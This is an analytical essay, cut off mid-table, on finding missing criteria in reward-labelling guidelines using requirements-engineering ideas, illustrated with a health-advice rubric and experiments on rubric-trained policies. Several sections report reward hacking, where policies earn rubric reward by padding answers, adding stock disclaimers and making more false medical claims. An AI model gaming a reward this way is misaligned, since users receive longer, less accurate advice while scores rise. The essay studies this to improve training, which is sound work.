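# Finding missing criteria in reward-labelling guidelines: a requirements-engineering approach

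## How written criteria become a reward, and what counts as a missing requirement

Developers train a large language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict text, then practises writing responses. In the second stage, the training algorithm uses a number called the reward as a measure of how good each response was. A program can work out the reward for an arithmetic problem by checking the answer. Medical advice and cover letters can't be checked this way, so their reward is usually based on a labelling guideline, a document containing criteria and instructions for scoring or comparing responses for training. A criterion is one checkable statement in the guideline about what a response should or should not do. A person who applies the guideline is an annotator, a language model that does the same job is a judge, and the model being trained is the policy.

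If a guideline lacks a criterion it needs, annotators and judges can apply it correctly and still reward bad responses. Software engineers call this a missing requirement. Requirements engineering, the part of their field that works out what a system has to achieve, has methods for looking for such gaps, counting them and repairing them. Most of these methods come from work on systems such as spacecraft and trains, so each one needs evidence that it works for reward labelling before anyone relies on it there.

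### From a criterion to the policy

Take an invented guideline for answers to health questions. It has five criteria, all with the same weight:

1. The response names likely causes.
2. The response lists warning signs.
3. The response says when to see a doctor.
4. The response is polite.
5. The response is clearly laid out.

Suppose a user writes that one calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight. The policy writes several responses. A judge receives the message, one of the responses and the text of criterion 3, and returns 1 if the response satisfies the criterion and 0 otherwise. It does the same for the other four criteria. A program averages the five verdicts, so a response that meets every criterion except criterion 3 earns 0.8 and one that meets all five earns 1.0.

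The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make higher-reward responses more likely. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this, compares each response's reward with the average for responses to the same question, so only differences between these rewards count. If some responses include advice on when to see a doctor and others leave it out, the policy moves towards giving that advice. But if two responses differ only in that one includes an invented dose of aspirin, both earn the same reward, and training does not favour the one without it.

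A guideline in the form of a weighted list of criteria, often written for a single prompt, is a rubric. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the general formula for the reward:

$$r(x,\hat{y}) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,\hat{y})}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $\hat{y}$ is the policy's response to it, and $k$ is the number of criteria. $c_j(x,\hat{y})$ is the verdict, 1 or 0, on criterion $j$, and $w_j$ is that criterion's weight. Dividing by the total weight makes the reward comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. In the health guideline, $k$ is 5 and every weight is 1. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a maths problem with a known answer is a special case with one criterion of weight 1, which is satisfied when the response matches the answer.

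In their experiments, a language model tagged each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers converted the tags to weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They phrased pitfalls positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the weight by avoiding the fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the formula with negative weights for unwanted properties, and a response earns the absolute value of such a weight when the property is absent. Both methods allow absence-based criteria, which require that something, such as a false claim, be absent. The first three criteria of the health guideline are presence-based because they give credit for containing something. Although the formula allows negative weights, every weight in the datasets that Mahmoud and colleagues used was positive.

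*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) sharply distinguishes the choice of criteria from the choice of how to combine them. Under a sum, doing well on one criterion can make up for failing another. A health answer that never mentions a doctor earns 0.8, and so does a rude answer with excellent advice. Someone may well object to those scores, but the fault lies in the weights or the addition, because no criterion is missing from the list. Gunjal and colleagues also tried what they call implicit aggregation, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. It did better overall than their weighted sum. A judge that gives a single rating has some room to mark down a fault that no criterion covers, while a judge that scores item by item does not.

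### Comparison instructions, rubrics and company-wide documents

Training a general-purpose assistant on human comparisons dates from 2022 and InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Researchers had already used the technique on games and on summarising text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairs. From these pairs, a second model, the reward model, learned to give each response a single number, so that the difference between two responses' numbers is the log odds that an annotator would prefer one to the other. OpenAI then trained the policy using that number as the reward.

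An annotator weighs helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness together and gives a single ranking, so the criteria never enter the reward separately. The instructions that Ouyang and colleagues published for their final evaluations tell annotators to use their "best judgment" on hard trade-offs and, in borderline cases, to ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. Someone who spots an invented dose can therefore rank the response lower even if the instructions don't forbid it. Annotators' common sense makes up for some missing criteria, but it also hides that they are missing, because a ranking doesn't record the reason for it.

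By 2026, human comparison is one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) also lists automatic checks for mathematics and code, and rubrics for open-ended tasks. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping the conventional reward model. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek prepares training data with rubrics and uses the policy itself as the judge, with only a small set of human annotations. In *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a judge compares most open-ended responses with a fixed reference response, while a rubric-based judge marks research reports as satisfying, partially satisfying or not satisfying what the rubric specifies. In *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Shan and Shao (2026) also find rubric-like criteria in the reports on Kimi K2, GLM-5 and Qwen3, but caution that developers document these practices only partially.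 All of these models come from Chinese labs, so developers elsewhere may work differently.

Prompt-specific rubrics are usually written by a language model. Gunjal and colleagues had models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts, working from a reference answer to each. They also trained a policy using one fixed list for every prompt, with criteria such as "response is concise". That policy did worse, which they explain by saying that generic criteria miss what a particular prompt requires and the common ways of getting it wrong. The health guideline is also a generic list. Tailoring the criteria to each prompt helps, but it creates many more documents to check. Nobody is going to proofread 40,000 rubrics, so an auditor has to examine the instructions and reference answers used to produce them, plus a sample of the rubrics.

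Both sit below documents that cover everything a company's models do. One such document is OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". A constitution is a list of principles with a similar role. The term comes from Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a model criticises and compares responses using such principles. Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a probability distribution $P(\mathcal{R})$ over possible criteria before anyone has seen a prompt, and a rubric as a draw from $P(\mathcal{R} \mid x)$, the distribution once the prompt $x$ is known. They offer this as a way to organise the field, and say that most systems do not perform the exact calculation.

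The picture helps an audit by showing one place where criteria get lost. The company behind the health guideline may have a constitution that covers truthfulness well, but none of the guideline's five criteria requires it, and the reward depends only on those five.

### What a specification has to guarantee

A program can meet its specification exactly and still fail the people who ordered it. Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave worked out how this happens in a series of papers in the 1990s, above all in "Four dark corners of requirements engineering" (1997). By Zave's own account, that paper settles what requirements, specifications and knowledge of the program's surroundings are, how they relate, and what it means for requirements engineering to be complete.

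Van Lamsweerde's *From Worlds to Machines* explains the framework with an automatic handbrake. People want the brake to release when the driver wants to set off. The software cannot observe what the driver wants. It can only read an engine-speed sensor and set a brake signal, so its specification is to set the signal to "off" when the sensor reads "up". Whether this helps the driver depends on facts outside the software. The sensor has to track the engine, the signal has to move the brake, and the engine has to speed up only when a driver who wants to leave presses the accelerator. The last assumption is false because air conditioning also raises engine speed. On a hot day, the car may therefore release the handbrake when the driver does not want to leave, even though the software has met its specification.

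Van Lamsweerde writes the condition that a sound design must meet like this:

$$\{\text{SPEC}, \text{ASM}, \text{DOM}\} \models \text{Req}$$

SPEC is the specification, the statements that the machine must make true on its own. ASM is the set of assumptions about people and devices that the machine cannot enforce. DOM contains facts about the domain that hold regardless, such as physical laws. Req is the set of requirements, which are statements about the world. The symbol $\models$ means "guarantees", so whenever everything on the left is true, everything on the right is true too. The statements on the left must be consistent with one another, because in logic a contradiction guarantees anything.

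The same condition can be used to define completeness. *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* (van Lamsweerde, 2003) calls a set of requirements complete if, together with the expectations about the surroundings and the domain properties, it guarantees every goal. Terms vary slightly between authors, so from here on, a goal is something people want to be true in the world, an assumption is anything the writers take for granted about the world, and the specification is the text they write for the machine.

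In reward labelling, the criteria serve as the specification. One goal of the health guideline might be that a user with a dangerous condition reaches a doctor in time. Criterion 3 serves that goal, assuming that the user reads far enough to find the advice and that the advice is right. Neither assumption is safe, so meeting the criteria does not guarantee the goal. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* prints an answer from a rubric-trained policy in which the instruction to call 911 does not appear until after 2,165 characters. An answer that recommends a doctor "if the swelling lasts longer than six weeks" satisfies the literal words of criterion 3, but that advice could be fatal for a user with a blood clot in the leg.

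An omission can be defined as a place where the criteria, together with true assumptions, fail to guarantee a goal, and where guaranteeing it would require adding something to the guideline.

The analogy is loose in one respect. A program that violates its specification is faulty, and its makers can reject it. A reward only makes some responses more likely than others, and a policy's average reward may settle at 0.6. So even a complete guideline guarantees nothing about the trained model unless we also assume that training makes high-scoring responses common, including on new prompts. Many goals are also matters of degree. Van Lamsweerde calls these soft goals and handles them with qualitative reasoning, and he notes that engineers have little support for requirements of the form "in at least X% of the cases". For labelling, it seems best to put the condition as a question about scores, asking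 whether every response with full marks serves the goal if the assumptions hold. An auditor can work on that question before training begins.

### Omission and its neighbours

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, studies accidents in software-controlled systems. In *Completeness in Formal Specification Language Design for Process-Control Systems* (2000), she writes that accidents and major losses involving computers usually come from incomplete or otherwise flawed requirements and seldom from coding errors. For commercial projects, van Lamsweerde cites a 1995 survey of 350 US companies by the Standish Group, a consultancy, in which 13% of responses named incomplete requirements as a major source of project failure.

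Van Lamsweerde lists nine kinds of deficiency in requirements and marks four as critical errors: incompleteness, inconsistency, inadequacy and ambiguity. The table gives an example of each from the health guideline, though two of the examples use a version to which somebody has added a bad criterion. It also includes labelling error, which people easily mistake for a fault in the document.

| Problem | What is wrong | Example |
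|---|---|---|
| Omission (incompleteness) | The guideline lacks something its goals need | No criterion concerns the doses that a response recommends |
| Ambiguity | Careful readers can take a criterion in different ways | "Names likely causes" leaves open whether one cause is enough |
| Contradiction (inconsistency) | No response can satisfy all the criteria together | Somebody adds "uses no more than ten words" |
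| Inadequacy | A criterion is clear and demands the wrong thing | Somebody adds "always recommends an urgent appointment", and people with hiccups fill the clinic |
| Labelling error | The guideline is sound and somebody misapplies it | A judge credits criterion 3 because the word "doctor" occurs in the response |

Mahmoud and colleagues show how to separate labelling error from faults in the rubric. They have the training judge and a panel of three stronger judges apply the same rubric to the same responses, so any disagreement must come from the judging. GPT-4o-mini, a cheap judge, matched the panel's majority on 82.9% of verdicts in medicine and 75.8% in science, while the stronger GPT-OSS-120B reached 92.1% in both. The researchers then classified 53,447 cases in which the training judge gave credit that the whole panel denied. In the largest group, 32.9%, the criterion required two things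 and the judge gave credit for only one. To find faults in the rubric, they instead compare strong judges that have the rubric with strong judges that do not.

Labelling errors and missing criteria also need different remedies. A better judge makes fewer labelling errors but does not supply missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even after a switch to a strong judge, reward hacking (gaining reward while moving away from what the reward was meant to measure) persisted where the rubric did not mention important failures.

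Annotators tend to expose ambiguity and contradiction by disagreeing or asking questions. Ouyang and colleagues answered such questions in a shared chat room and amended instructions that were "confusing or inconsistent". Omissions prompt neither disagreement nor questions. Two annotators who follow the health guideline will agree that a polite, tidy answer with an invented dose deserves full marks. Neither high agreement nor a satisfied workforce is therefore evidence that a guideline is complete. All nineteen InstructGPT annotators who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. Yet those annotators had put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data, and the researchers reversed the order for the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The original order was closer to what the table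 calls inadequacy than to omission, and the clarity of the instructions did not reveal it.

The border between ambiguity and omission is not always sharp. Shan and Shao use the word "underspecification" for criteria that state what to evaluate but not how, as criterion 3 does. "Says when to see a doctor" could be read as "says *correctly* when to see a doctor", in which case the defect is ambiguity and rewording fixes it. But no reading of the five criteria covers a made-up dose of aspirin. A fair test is to call a requirement missing only when no sensible reading of the existing text settles the case. Otherwise, the text needs clearer wording.

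Careful proofreading is a poor way to find what is missing. Leveson reports psychological experiments in which people who worked from an incomplete description of a problem did worse than people who had no description at all. In one experiment, which used diagrams of how a system could fail, both experts and novices overlooked what the researchers had left out, although the experts could be expected to know about it. The psychologist who ran it attributed this to "out of sight, out of mind". None of these experiments used labelling guidelines, but there is little reason to think that a reviewer given five neat criteria would do better.

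### Completeness, and how much of it is enough

A guideline is internally complete if it gives a verdict for every case that its own terms allow. The health guideline is incomplete in this sense. "How much iron is there in spinach?" is a health question, but it describes no symptom, so the criterion "names likely causes" has nothing to apply to. The guideline doesn't specify whether the judge should enter 1, enter 0 or skip the criterion. A careful reader can find this gap from the document alone.

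External completeness is more demanding. A guideline is externally complete if it covers everything its purpose requires, including what nobody has yet written down. Leveson makes the same distinction for control software. Engineers can check that a specification defines a behaviour for every possible input in every state, but she points out that this does not guarantee that they have stated all their assumptions about the surroundings, or that the software has a response to every condition the surroundings can produce. In the spinach example, adding the rule "skip any criterion that does not apply" lets the judge score answers about spinach, but the answer with the invented dose still earns 1.0.

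No specification can be fully externally complete. As Leveson puts it, the only truly complete specification of a thing would be the thing itself, and she replaces the ideal with *sufficient* completeness. A specification is sufficiently complete if it distinguishes wanted implementations from unwanted ones on the properties that designers and customers care about. Likewise, a guideline is sufficiently complete if it distinguishes wanted behaviour from unwanted behaviour in the respects people care about.

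That definition suggests challenging a guideline by producing two responses, one wanted and one unwanted, that receive the same score. For example, two answers about the sore calf score the same even though one gives the safe dose of aspirin and the other, otherwise identical, gives ten times as much, so the health guideline is not sufficiently complete. Two answers that differ only in British and American spelling also score the same, but that doesn't make the guideline incomplete, because nobody minds the difference. The flaw is more serious when the unwanted response scores *higher*.

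The standard is only as good as its list of things people care about, which the definition does not supply. For safety-critical systems, Leveson would draw part of that list from an analysis of hazards, which are system states that can lead to a loss someone cares about. Companies sometimes limit a claim of completeness to one kind of decision. According to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, one section of an earlier version was "intended to be comprehensive" about the reasons its models should refuse a request. A single justified refusal that fits none of the listed reasons would disprove that claim.

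## What a missing criterion does to the trained model

Suppose the policy writes two answers to the user whose calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight. The first is a single sentence: "Please have a doctor look at that calf today, because it shouldn't wait." The second is a page long, with neat headings. It lists a strain, a cramp and a blood clot as likely causes, tells the user to see a doctor if chest pain or breathlessness appears, and politely wishes them well. It also falsely states that people who exercise regularly don't get blood clots, so a keen runner needn't worry. A runner with a clot who believes this may stay at home.

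| Criterion | Short, true answer | Long answer with a false reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| Names likely causes | 0 | 1 |
| Lists warning signs | 0 | 1 |
| Says when to see a doctor | 1 | 1 |
| Is polite | 1 | 1 |
| Is clearly laid out | 1 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **0.6** | **1.0** |

Every verdict in the table is correct. If these two answers form the whole group that GRPO compares, the average reward is 0.8. The true answer scores 0.2 below that and the dangerous one 0.2 above, so training makes answers like the dangerous one more likely.

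The long answer would still have scored 1.0 without the false sentence. But the criteria for causes and warning signs reward the policy for saying more, and no criterion penalises false claims. Suppose each medical claim the policy makes has a 5% chance of being wrong. An answer with 4 claims then contains 0.2 false ones on average, and an answer with 20 contains one, so users read five times as many false claims even though the error rate per claim hasn't changed.

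### Why agreement between annotators does not measure completeness

Companies often check labelling quality by giving two annotators the same responses and counting how often their verdicts match. As with the invented dose of aspirin, two careful annotators will both give the long answer full marks. They would also agree if someone deleted the false reassurance, so the agreement rate would be the same for both versions. Adding annotators or correcting for chance agreement would not help, because both methods still use verdicts on the existing criteria.

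Agreement can even fall when a guideline improves. Suppose two annotators agree on 95% of their verdicts under the five criteria. Somebody then adds a sixth, "every medical claim is true", on which they agree only 70% of the time because checking it takes expertise. Overall agreement drops to about 91%. The guideline now covers something important that it used to miss, but a manager who watches only the agreement figure will think the guideline has got worse and may remove the new criterion.

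### What optimisation does to qualities that nobody scores

The calf example shows that an incomplete guideline can rank the worse of two answers higher, but it doesn't show that training will find such answers. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a formal argument that training will find them under certain conditions.

In the model, a person cares about $L$ attributes of the world. A state of the world is a list of their values, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, and the person's utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. A machine receives a proxy utility $\tilde{U}$, which includes only $J < L$ of the attributes and rises with each of those. Limited resources are represented by a constraint $C(s) \le 0$, where $C$ also rises with every attribute, so once the machine reaches the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute $i$ also has a lowest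 possible value $b_i$. The functions $U$, $\tilde{U}$ and $C$ are continuous. The machine increases the proxy utility until it is as close as possible to its highest attainable value.

Their first theorem concerns the attributes that the proxy leaves out. If the process settles at some state $s^*$, then

$$s^*_k = b_k \quad \text{for every unmentioned attribute } k.$$

To prove this, suppose some unmentioned attribute were still above its minimum at $s^*$. The machine could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. The new state is possible and has a higher proxy utility, so the process would not have settled at $s^*$.

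This need not leave the person worse off, since they may gain more from the mentioned attributes than they lose on the others. The second theorem gives conditions under which they lose overall. It requires that, for every utility level $u$, the set of states with $C(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact, which means roughly that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than $u$. This holds if and only if, for any $u$, however low, any such proxy and any unmentioned attribute, a low enough minimum for that attribute guarantees that optimisation eventually brings utility down to $u$ or below.

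Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designers include only two of these in the proxy. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, ending below its starting value whichever two they choose.

The second theorem fits reward labelling poorly. The philosopher Sven Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness rules out any utility function with a worst possible value, and people usually rate responses on scales that have one, such as 1 to 7. He also notes that the theorem guarantees harm only if the unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. His example has two non-negative features, $x$ and $y$. Utility is $x + y$, the constraint is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$, and the proxy is $x$ alone. In reward labelling, $x$ could stand for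 how much an answer covers and $y$ for how accurate it is. Utility is highest, at 6.64, when both are about 3.32. Maximising the proxy leads to $x \approx 4.25$ and $y = 0$, for a utility of 4.25. That is a loss from a starting point of (3, 3), where utility is 6, but a small gain from (2, 2), where it is 4.

Neth therefore proposes a different condition, called Actual Balance. It requires that some unmentioned feature starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Given the first theorem, optimising the proxy must then lead to a state worse than the starting one. The condition holds for the starting point (3, 3) but not for (2, 2). It works for bounded scales, and it is plausible for health advice, since an answer with no regard for the truth is worse than what most untrained models write now.

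Three of the model's assumptions still need care. First, it assumes a trade-off between what the reward covers and what it leaves out. Coverage competes with brevity, but a true sentence takes up no more room than a false one, so a policy could in principle cover more without becoming less accurate per claim. Second, it assumes that the proxy keeps rising, but the score under the health guideline cannot exceed 1.0, and once a policy reaches that score, sacrificing more accuracy gains nothing. Third, the theorems describe where optimisation ends up if it runs to completion, but developers stop training well before that, and many add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The theorems give a reason to expect damage, but experiments are needed to measure how much occurs in practice.

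Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The first is to stop the machine from affecting attributes the proxy omits, which they admit is hard when nobody has a list of them. The second is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time including the attributes that matter most in the current state. Neth objects that the second remedy requires measuring every attribute, and that people use proxies because they can't do this. Writers of a labelling guideline face the same difficulty, since they can revise it as often as they like and still not know what to add.

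### An experiment that separates judge error from gaps in the rubric

The most detailed experimental evidence comes from Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI, a training-data company. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with model-generated rubrics from the RubricHub collection. Each domain had two runs, one with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and one with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge. The settings were otherwise identical across the four runs. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which took no part in training, graded the results.

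To measure judge error, the researchers gave the panel the same rubrics as the training judge. Every 25 training steps, they calculated what share, by weight, of the criteria newly credited by the training judge all three panel members found unmet. Under the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Two larger versions of the policy, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same rise in medicine under the weak judge.

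A good judge may not solve most of the problem, because the rubric itself can have gaps. To look for them, Mahmoud and colleagues took the medical run with the strong judge and compared the trained model's responses with those of the base model (the same model before this training). A panel of three judge models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the base model on 78.4% without it. The panel reached a majority verdict under both conditions on 432 of the 500 prompts. On 304 of these, it favoured the trained model with the rubric and the base model without it, while the opposite split occurred on only 8.

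The judges without a rubric also rated each response from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and overall. These are the averages across all three judges, with changes that the researchers calculated before rounding:

| Dimension | Base model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
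| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

"Completeness" here means how much of the question a response covers, and it is the only dimension that improved. A separate comparison covers all four runs, but its figures differ slightly and are comparable only with each other. In that comparison, overall quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science under the weak judge, and by 0.95 and 0.31 under the strong one. The stronger judge therefore roughly halved the fall in medicine and cut it by about four-fifths in science. Judges without a rubric still preferred the base model in every run.

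The experiment also shows that high agreement among panel members is weak evidence that a rubric captures their preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, on responses from the untrained model, each member's rubric verdicts matched those of the other two between 95% and 97% of the time. Yet taking the rubric away reversed the panel's overall preference on most prompts.

Two other checks would also have missed the decline. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the score of the policy trained with the strong judge rose from 0.214 to 0.316. The researchers also devised a warning signal that needs no outside judge. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary behaviour resembles its behaviour when it is given the rubric. The signal closely tracked the panel's rubric-based reward in all four runs, so it is useful for spotting when training with a weak judge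 has stopped improving the policy on the rubric. But it can't detect a quality that the rubric omits, because it compares the policy only with its own rubric-guided behaviour.

### What the rubrics paid for

To look for an explanation in the rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for 500 medical prompts. Presence-based criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, absence-based criteria 8.6%, and unclassified criteria 1.1%. Almost half the total weight, 49.4%, went to criteria that require a specific assertion, such as a statement about how blood plasma changes in pregnancy. Criteria that require the judge to check whether the response is correct carried 3.6%.

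The researchers suggest that this imbalance arises because it is much easier to list what a good answer should contain than all the ways an answer can be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

During training, the share of the presence-based weight that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a healthcare provider, which went from 25.6% to 60.4%. A stock sentence at the end of an answer can satisfy such a criterion. Satisfaction of the absence-based criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The policy still earned less than half of the presence-based weight, so it was far from the point at which the pressure to add material would stop.

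The data on false claims match the arithmetic of the calf example. For 200 prompts at eight points in training, the researchers counted the claims in each response and how many were wrong. They compared each prompt only with itself over time, because hard prompts have both lower rubric scores and more errors, and pooling all the prompts would hide the effect. As satisfaction of presence-based criteria rose, so did the number of claims (a correlation of 0.44) and the number of incorrect claims (0.20). The proportion of claims that were incorrect was almost uncorrelated with satisfaction (−0.01), so the link is with how much the policy says, with no sign that it became less accurate per claim.

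This also helps explain the fall in factual correctness. Under the rating instructions, one or two minor errors earn a 5 and five or more false claims earn a 1, so a response nearly three times as long with the same error rate will usually score lower. Scoring by the number of errors seems right for patients, since one false reassurance can do harm however many true sentences surround it.

### How much of the decline comes from missing criteria

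Mahmoud and colleagues call their analysis of the rubrics correlational. They did not train a second policy with more absence-based criteria to see whether the decline went away, but they name this as a next step. They also trained only one policy per configuration, so their confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. They tested the larger policies for judge error under a weak judge, but not for gaps in the rubric.

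The reference is a panel of language models, which may miss the same problems as one another and as the training judges. The researchers compared the panel with medical and science experts, and its members scored about 80 out of 100 on a measure that balances accuracy on passes and fails. But that comparison covered verdicts on single criteria, while the reversal depends on judgements of overall quality. The term "rubric-free" is also slightly inaccurate for these judges, because their prompt defines the five dimensions and includes an instruction to score a long response with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Part of the reversal is therefore a difference between two written standards. I would not dismiss the result for that reason, since most people would want medical advice judged by the standard in the prompt, but the size of the reversal depends on the prompt's wording.

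Some of these rubrics do require that the answer contain no medically incorrect statements, but they give that criterion little weight. The 90.2% to 8.6% split therefore mixes rubrics that omit a penalty with rubrics that underweight it.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes the same reversal in medicine with a newer policy, Qwen3-4B, but explains it differently, attributing much of it to adding up the criteria. Training on a weighted sum raised the policy's score on HealthBench's prompt-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria, held out from training, which check whether a response gets the decision right for the particular user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly. The same judge scored both sets, so the difference must come from what the criteria check.

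The researchers then changed only how the verdicts combine. They sorted the existing criteria into groups and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. The held-out score was then 34.9, which recovers about a third of the loss. Each figure is an average over three training runs. Making responses 42% shorter recovered almost nothing, so length alone does not explain the fall.

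That is good evidence that missing criteria don't explain the whole loss. But about two-thirds of the loss remains, and some of it does seem to come from missing criteria. When the researchers edited answers to recommend a high-risk test that the patient didn't need, the reward under the weighted sum rose by 0.3 points, less than the roughly 1 point by which harmless rephrasing moved it. The needless test went unpenalized because no criterion forbade it. Neither paper cleanly separates the effects of the two causes, and they may well reinforce each other, since a sum rewards extra material even when it contains faults that no criterion covers.

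The size of the harm varies with the subject. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. So an incomplete rubric can still train a better model, as is also possible in Neth's example for anyone who starts at (2, 2). All of the evidence on rubric gaps in these two papers comes from policies with at most 8 billion parameters. A stronger model makes fewer errors per claim, which should reduce the harm, but it is also better at finding whatever earns reward. I don't know which effect would be larger.

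### Whether annotators' own judgement fills the gaps

If the guideline has no criterion covering the false reassurance, annotators who score item by item can mark it down only by entering a wrong verdict on some other criterion. Annotators who rank whole responses or give a single rating, as the InstructGPT annotators did, can more easily use common sense to mark it down.

The experiments behind Leveson's warning about incomplete descriptions are relevant here. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a study they had published two years earlier. It used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the ways a system can fail into branches, to show why a car might not start. One group of students saw six named branches, including the battery, the fuel system and the ignition, plus a seventh for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six named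 branches removed. Everyone estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they saw.

The students who saw the full tree put 7.8 failures in 100 under "other". The researchers removed the starting system, the ignition and mischief, such as vandalism, from the tree they showed another group. Going by the first group's estimates, this group should have put 46.8 under "other", but they put only twice as many there as the first group. They assigned the rest to the three systems they could still see, even though the instructions had told them that the named categories probably didn't cover all possibilities and they could have put the missing causes under "other".

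Slovic and colleagues repeated the study with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, and found them almost as insensitive to the missing branches as the students. In another follow-up, people who saw a pruned tree also judged starting failures to be less likely overall. Leveson's explanation for the wider pattern is that people treat a description as comprehensive and truthful, and so fail to consider what it omits.

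For labelling, this suggests that an "other problems" box or a line telling annotators to use their judgement will catch less than the guideline's writers hope. But the students had to recall causes that nothing on the page suggested, while an annotator can see the false sentence in the response, and recognising a fault is easier than thinking of one. The experiments are therefore a better guide to omissions, such as not asking whether the user is pregnant or takes blood thinners, than to visible errors, though an annotator who knows no medicine may miss those too.

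*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* provides a more direct test with model judges. It also covers training with implicit aggregation, the single rating for a whole rubric that Gunjal and colleagues tried. The held-out score fell from 54.1 before training to 26.0 with the weighted sum, but only to 36.7 with implicit aggregation. That is a real improvement, but more than 60% of the loss remains. The improvement may not come from the judge noticing unlisted faults, because grouping the criteria helped nearly as much.

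Annotators who use their own judgement won't all use it the same way. One marks down the false reassurance, another misses it, and a third sees it but thinks the guideline doesn't allow a deduction. The missing criterion then shows up as disagreement between annotators, which the team could investigate. If the team instead tells everyone to stick to the written criteria, agreement goes back up and responses with the false reassurance get full marks again.

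## First step: write down what the labels are for and trace each goal to a criterion

A criterion can only be missing relative to a goal. If the company behind the health guideline wanted only polite, tidy answers that mention a doctor, its five criteria would be enough. An audit therefore starts with a list of what the company wants the labels to achieve. It is best to write that list before rereading the criteria, because someone who has just read them will probably overlook what is missing, as the mechanics did with the pruned fault tree.

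### Goals, stakeholders and assumptions

Each stakeholder suggests goals that the others might not. The user is the obvious one to start with, but the patient may be someone else, such as a baby whose father asks about its fever. The baby can't complain about the answer. Clinic staff have to see everyone who comes in because of an answer, and people already in the queue wait longer when healthy users turn up. The company wants users to come back.

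The list should contain only goals. "The answer mentions a doctor" is already a criterion, and if it goes on the list, nobody will ask whether mentioning a doctor is enough.

Companies that publish a document on intended behaviour already have part of the list. The April 11, 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) has a section called "Do not lie", which also covers withholding information that would change the user's understanding of the truth. Another section, "Express uncertainty", ranks outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Under the health guideline, a confident right answer and a confident wrong answer can get the same score.

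The auditor also writes down what has to be true for a criterion to achieve its goal. For criterion 3, the advice has to be correct, the user has to read far enough to find it, and the user has to be able to afford a doctor. The guideline can require advice to be correct and prominent, so correctness and prominence each become a goal. It can't make doctors affordable, but the company should still know that it is relying on users being able to afford one. A later step in the audit, working back from possible harms, will add more goals.

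### The traceability table

In requirements engineering, traceability means recording links in both directions between each goal and whatever serves it. For reward labelling, the links that matter are from each goal to its criterion, to the reward signal that carries the criterion into training, and to the test that checks the trained model before release.

Suppose the health company tests every new model in three ways. It has 200 descriptions of emergencies with doctors' verdicts on how urgently each patient needs care, 100 questions about doses of common medicines, and a survey in which users rate answers for clarity and politeness. Its table might look like this:

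| Goal | Who needs it | Criterion | Reward signal | Release test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user with a dangerous condition reaches a doctor in time | Users, their families | 2 and 3 | Judge's verdicts, 40% of the reward | Emergency cases |
| Users understand what may be wrong | Users | 1 and 5 | Judge's verdicts, 40% | Survey (clarity) |
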